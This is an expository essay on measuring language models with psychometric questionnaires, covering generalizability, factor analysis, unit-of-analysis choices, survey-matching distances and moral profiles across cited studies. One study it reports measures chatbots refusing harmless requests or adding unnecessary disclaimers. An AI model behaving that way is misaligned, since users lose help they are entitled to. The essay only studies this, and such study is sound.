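| Design | Repeatability with the same methods | G |
|---|---|---|
| One questionnaire, 1 run | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| One questionnaire, 20 runs | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Four methods, 5 runs each | 0.98 | 0.33 |
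| Twenty methods, 1 run each | 0.97 | 0.69 |

The last three designs need the same number of runs. Repeating the questionnaire 20 times makes its score almost perfectly reproducible but barely raises G, because averaging over repetitions does not remove the interaction. *GYROval* cites a real analysis by Žatuchin in which going from 1 to 20 repetitions raised the coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

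The formula for G leaves out the method component because a shift that affects every model equally doesn't change their ranking. Such a shift still matters when a researcher compares a model's score with the average American's. *GYROval* tested 20 models and found that their ranking on cultural values held across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even though absolute scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. But all its questions offered a choice between two actions, so the ranking could still change if models answered in free text.

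Estimates of G are uncertain when a study includes few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyzed safety scores for five models on four benchmarks, running each model inside four kinds of supporting software. G was 0.25, and the interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the variance. But the 95% interval for G ran from 0 to 0.88, so the ranking of the models could be anywhere from useless to good.

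A moral profile needs a slightly different calculation, because it describes how a model's foundations compare with one another. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses a version for such profiles. Applied to moral foundations, it is

G(profile) = σ²(model × foundation) / [σ²(model × foundation) + σ²(model × foundation × method)/k + σ²(error)/(kn)]

The numerator is large if, for example, one model consistently scores higher than others on care and lower on purity. A tendency to rate every foundation highly doesn't contribute to it. Neither does the fact that nearly all models put care above purity, since that is a difference between foundations, not between models.

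### A repeatable questionnaire that predicts little

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) provides a real case much like the invented one. Questionnaires written for people might fail simply because their constructs don't suit language models. So Contreras wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers, and gave them to each of 25 models 30 times.

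The answers formed five scales, all with an alpha of at least 0.93, and the scores correlated at 0.965 or more between runs. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them on the same five qualities. The average correlation between a model's description of itself and the human ratings was 0.09. Even with the noise in the ratings, the correlation could have reached 0.55 to 0.78.

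Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, though its interval included zero. For guardedness, the quality that people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Even the two kinds of self-report that Contreras wrote for the same qualities, direct statements and short scenarios with four possible answers, gave unrelated rankings of the models, with an average correlation of −0.07.

Three language models also rated the responses. For responsiveness (how well a model adapts to the user), the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with these ratings but only 0.18 with the human ones. The difference was barely statistically significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive. Self-descriptions and ratings by a language model may share a bias, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between self-descriptions and human ratings.

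Other researchers have measured the influence of the prompt more directly. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave two personality questionnaires to 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They combined five personas with five equivalent versions each of the persona's wording, the instruction, the item and the option symbols. That makes 625 prompts per persona and item. They then calculated

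artifact share = A / (A + B)

where A is the variation explained by the four prompt components and B the variation explained by the choice of persona. If the prompt explains 25% and the persona 15%, the artifact share is 62.5%, and the remaining 60% of the variation doesn't enter the calculation.

The artifact share exceeded 50% for many items, including some in the largest models. Instructions and option symbols usually had larger effects than paraphrasing. The test is demanding because the persona descriptions may have contained little about the traits in question. It also measures how well models express an assigned character, so a high artifact share doesn't show that a model's answers without a persona depend as much on the method of asking.

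### Factor analysis

The methods so far take the constructs for granted. Factor analysis tests whether the items form the expected groups in the first place. It treats each answer as the sum of an unobserved quantity, called a factor, and everything else that affects the item:

xᵢ = λᵢW + εᵢ

Here W is the factor, such as extraversion, λᵢ is the loading of item i, and εᵢ is the remainder. If answers and factor are standardized and the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two items on the same factor is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 imply a correlation of 0.56.

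Exploratory factor analysis groups items based on the correlations between them. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies the groups in advance and checks how well they reproduce the observed correlations. Researchers often measure this fit with the comparative fit index (CFI) and usually consider 0.95 or more acceptable.

In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave 365 people and three GPT models a questionnaire on six personality traits and another on dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. They collected about 400 sets of answers per model at temperatures between 0 and 1. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which ruled out a factor analysis. The other two models' answers to the dark-trait questionnaire had too little in common to form factors.

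On the six-trait questionnaire, the human answers formed mostly sensible groups, although the comparative fit index (CFI) was only 0.75. The confirmatory analysis of GPT-3.5 produced impossible correlations above 1, and the one for GPT-4 did not reach a solution. In the exploratory analysis, the first factor for both models consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, where agreeing indicates less of the trait. The models' answers therefore depended more on the direction of the wording than on the personality trait.

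Total scores alone would have given a different impression. In people, honesty and humility correlated negatively with the dark traits, at −0.33 to −0.57. GPT-4's correlations were also negative, at about −0.23, which a researcher might have taken as a sign that the questionnaires worked. GPT-3.5's were positive, at about +0.41, so runs that scored higher on honesty and humility also tended to score higher on the dark traits.

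Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, had three models answer a 60-item questionnaire on the Big Five traits as 100 different personas. None of the models reproduced the five groups of items found in people. These are the averages over the five traits when each item had its own conversation:

| Respondents | Cronbach's alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three subfactors per trait |
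|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

The alphas gave no sign that the questionnaire worked less well for GPT-4 than for people. With one factor per trait, the fit was also similar, though poor for both. When the researchers added the finer divisions that the questionnaire's developers had intended, such as sociability and assertiveness within extraversion, the fit improved for people but became much worse for GPT-4.

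These results concern old models and personality, so they don't necessarily apply to the MFQ. Even in people, the MFQ's items don't fit their intended groups well, so failing to find five foundations in a model's answers would be less surprising. A more basic question about both experiments is what the 400 runs or 100 personas were a sample of.

### One respondent or a population

Factor analysis, like Cronbach's alpha, gives different but correct results for the same questionnaire and models, depending on what counts as a respondent. Suppose 25 models differ in how much they value care, with a variance of 1, and each answer also contains independent noise with a variance of 0.25. If the researcher treats the models as respondents, any two care items correlate at 0.80, and a scale of six such items has an alpha of 0.96. If the researcher instead treats runs of one model as respondents, only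 the noise varies, and alpha is about 0.

Peereboom and colleagues treated each model as a population, because a language model has learned from text by many people and each run could be seen as a sample from that variety. They acknowledge that a model might instead resemble a single person, in which case the factors can't be estimated, since a questionnaire can't be validated on one person. They argue that even then, the correlations between honesty and the dark traits should have had the usual direction.

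That argument is doubtful, because correlations within one person can differ from correlations between people. Fast typists tend to make fewer errors than slow ones, but any one typist makes more errors when hurrying. Similarly, people who value honesty may be less cruel on average, but random variation between a single model's runs need not follow that pattern.

To measure the habit of agreeing, Sühr and colleagues treated each model as an individual and compared it with about a million people. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 agreed with items regardless of content far more than people usually do, and GPT-4 did so more than 89% of people did. This result doesn't depend on variation between runs, but the factor analysis needed variation, and there was too little without personas. With personas, the experiment tests how a model portrays differences between people rather than the structure of its own dispositions.

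*Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) suggests that researchers treat a model as one person answering repeatedly if its answers vary little across settings, and as a population if they vary a lot. The paper doesn't specify how much variation is enough. Temperature also affects which treatment applies, so the same model could count as one person at temperature 0 and as a population at temperature 1.

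Lin (2027) argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* that runs of one model are not independent as different people are, because they share the same parameters and training. A single model doesn't behave like one participant either. Lin warns against treating 1,000 outputs as 1,000 participants. If 25 models produce a correlation of 0.30 between two scores, the 95% interval is about −0.11 to 0.62. If a researcher ran each model 100 times and counted the outputs as 2,500 respondents, the interval would narrow to 0.26 to 0.34, although the study would still include only 25 models.

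According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), the unit of analysis should be the model when researchers compare models, the prompt condition when they study wording, and the run or session when they study repeatability. To validate a moral questionnaire for ranking models, researchers therefore need to test it on many different models.

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 50 models to 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, values and well-being. After each questionnaire was reduced to one score per model, a single dimension explained 47.1% of the variance in these scores, and 32 of the 45 questionnaires correlated with it at more than 0.50 in absolute value. Models at one end of this dimension were more likely to claim feelings and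 bodily sensations, and gave less socially desirable answers.

Differences between two models on different questionnaires may therefore come from the same response tendency. Models from the same developer can score differently on this dimension, as GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.3. The interpretation of the dimension is only partial, because human ratings of the items' content, including inner life and social desirability, explained 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were linked to it.

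### Matching averages and matching patterns

The choice of respondent also matters when researchers compare a model with a country. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026), Libovický asked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 143 questions from the World Values Survey in English, German and Czech. He compared their answers with survey data from the United States, Britain, Germany, Czechia, Iran and China, treating each complete conversation as one respondent.

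The models either gave just a number or justified their answer step by step first. Libovický also compared greedy decoding with random sampling. The table shows the mean squared difference between the models' English answers and the American averages, with every answer rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Step by step, greedy | Step by step, sampled |
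|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

For comparison, the difference was 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. With step-by-step answers and sampling, Mistral was about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to one another. When the same prompt was run with greedy decoding, Mistral's difference from Americans was more than twice the difference between Germany and Iran.

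Sampling brought every model closer to the American averages with both prompts. This may be partly because averaging many samples pulls a score toward the middle of the scale, where the averages of large populations often lie. Step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect. With sampling, it improved Mistral's match to the American averages and worsened EuroLLM's.

A model can match the average answer to every question and still combine its answers differently from people. Libovický therefore introduced the self-correlation distance. He calculated how strongly each pair of questions correlates across people and across the model's conversations, then compared the two sets of correlations. Apart from scaling, the distance is

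D = √Σ (rᵢⱼ(model) − rᵢⱼ(people))²

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between questions i and j. Suppose that support for religion in public life and the view that mothers should stay at home correlate at 0.3 among people but at 0.9 across a model's conversations. The averages could still match exactly, while this pair would add 0.36 to the sum.

Distances between two countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, while distances between a model and a country ranged from about 1.1 to 2.1. Mistral's best match on averages was 1.62 from the American pattern, because its answers were much more tightly linked to each other than people's answers were. Llama 3 matched less well on averages but was closer to the American pattern, at 1.29. Libovický concludes that comparing questions one at a time can make a model seem more similar to a population than it is.

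The measure is useful for simulating a population, but it is less informative about a model's own values because it again compares differences between people with differences between runs. A model with one settled opinion on each question and a little random noise in its answers would have correlations near zero, and so a large distance from people, without being inconsistent. The tight links may also have arisen because the model answered all the questions in one conversation, so an early conservative answer could have made later ones more conservative.

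### Three readings of a moral profile

A researcher who finds that a model scores high on care and low on authority can understand the result in at least three ways. The model may have a general disposition to give care more weight. It may have a disposition limited to a context, for example when it advises individuals but not when it drafts rules for an organization. Or the profile may be a by-product of the test, such as a response to recognizable items or to the order of the options. The readings make different predictions about two changes:

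| Reading | New format, same kind of situation | New kind of situation, same format |
|---|---|---|
| General disposition | Profile stays | Profile stays |
| Disposition limited to a context | Profile stays | Profile changes, in the same way each time |
| By-product of the test | Profile changes | Profile may stay |

A model's moral profile could reflect a general disposition, a disposition limited to certain contexts, or a by-product of the question format. To distinguish these, a researcher could give many models the same conflicts between care and authority in families, schools and companies, and ask for a rating, a choice and a written answer to each one. A general disposition would appear as large differences between models on each foundation that persist across situations and formats. A context-limited disposition would appear as an interaction between model and situation, and a by-product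 as an interaction between model and format. Repeating the same questionnaire can't separate the three explanations, because all of them allow a profile to be perfectly repeatable. Comparing the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) with free advice can't either, because it changes the format and the situation together.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that profiles are repeatable and specific to a model. The researchers gave nine models the MFQ and six other questionnaires five times each in Chinese and English. Runs of the same model resembled each other much more than runs of different models, so the researchers could identify a model from its answers. But scores for purity, loyalty and authority tended to be higher in Chinese than in English, and scores for fairness tended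 to be lower.

Stable differences between languages could reflect a disposition that appears only in certain contexts, but they could also be a by-product of the test. The models gave no valid answer to 17.2% of items in English and 9.5% in Chinese, and to 26.7% of loyalty items across both languages. Some of the difference between languages could therefore come from which questions the models answered. Shao and colleagues call the profiles context-dependent "signatures" and don't attribute human-like traits to the models.

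*STONIC* (2026) comes closer to the crossed experiment. It presents 5,144 situations to 35 model configurations in three formats, in which the model endorses an action, chooses between actions or responds freely. It also includes the PVQ-40 questionnaire, and it combines profiles from different formats only if there is evidence that they agree. According to *GYROval*, the results did not meet that standard, and the median rank correlation between the PVQ-40 and the free responses was 0.04. Such a low correlation is hard to reconcile with a strong general disposition. But the questionnaire and the situations also differ in content, so this figure can't separate the other two readings.

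A general disposition may still exist for some qualities. Lin describes an experiment in which Ma and colleagues tested indirectly whether models lean toward positive or negative words. The results correlated at more than 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models wrote. Both measures concern the tone of language, so they are much closer to each other than a rating of justice is to advice about a business decision. Still, the experiment shows that different methods can agree when applied to language models, so the low correlations elsewhere are not inevitable.

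Researchers can also disagree about whether a pattern in a model's answers is a disposition limited to one context or a by-product of the method. A model that always puts care first when asked to describe itself has, in a sense, a disposition limited to self-description. Whether this is worth measuring depends on whether the context occurs outside the test. Users sometimes ask chatbots about their values, so a profile that predicted those answers would have some use, but it wouldn't justify a claim about the model's advice.

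Agreement across formats and situations would not show what produces a model's moral profile. Lin points out that, on a causal view of validity, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the respondent and changes in it change the score. A model might recognize a fairness issue in every format and give the approved answer each time, even if it had no disposition toward fairness. Someone who only wants to predict the model's advice could ignore this possibility, at least until the model met a case in which the fair answer was hard to recognize.
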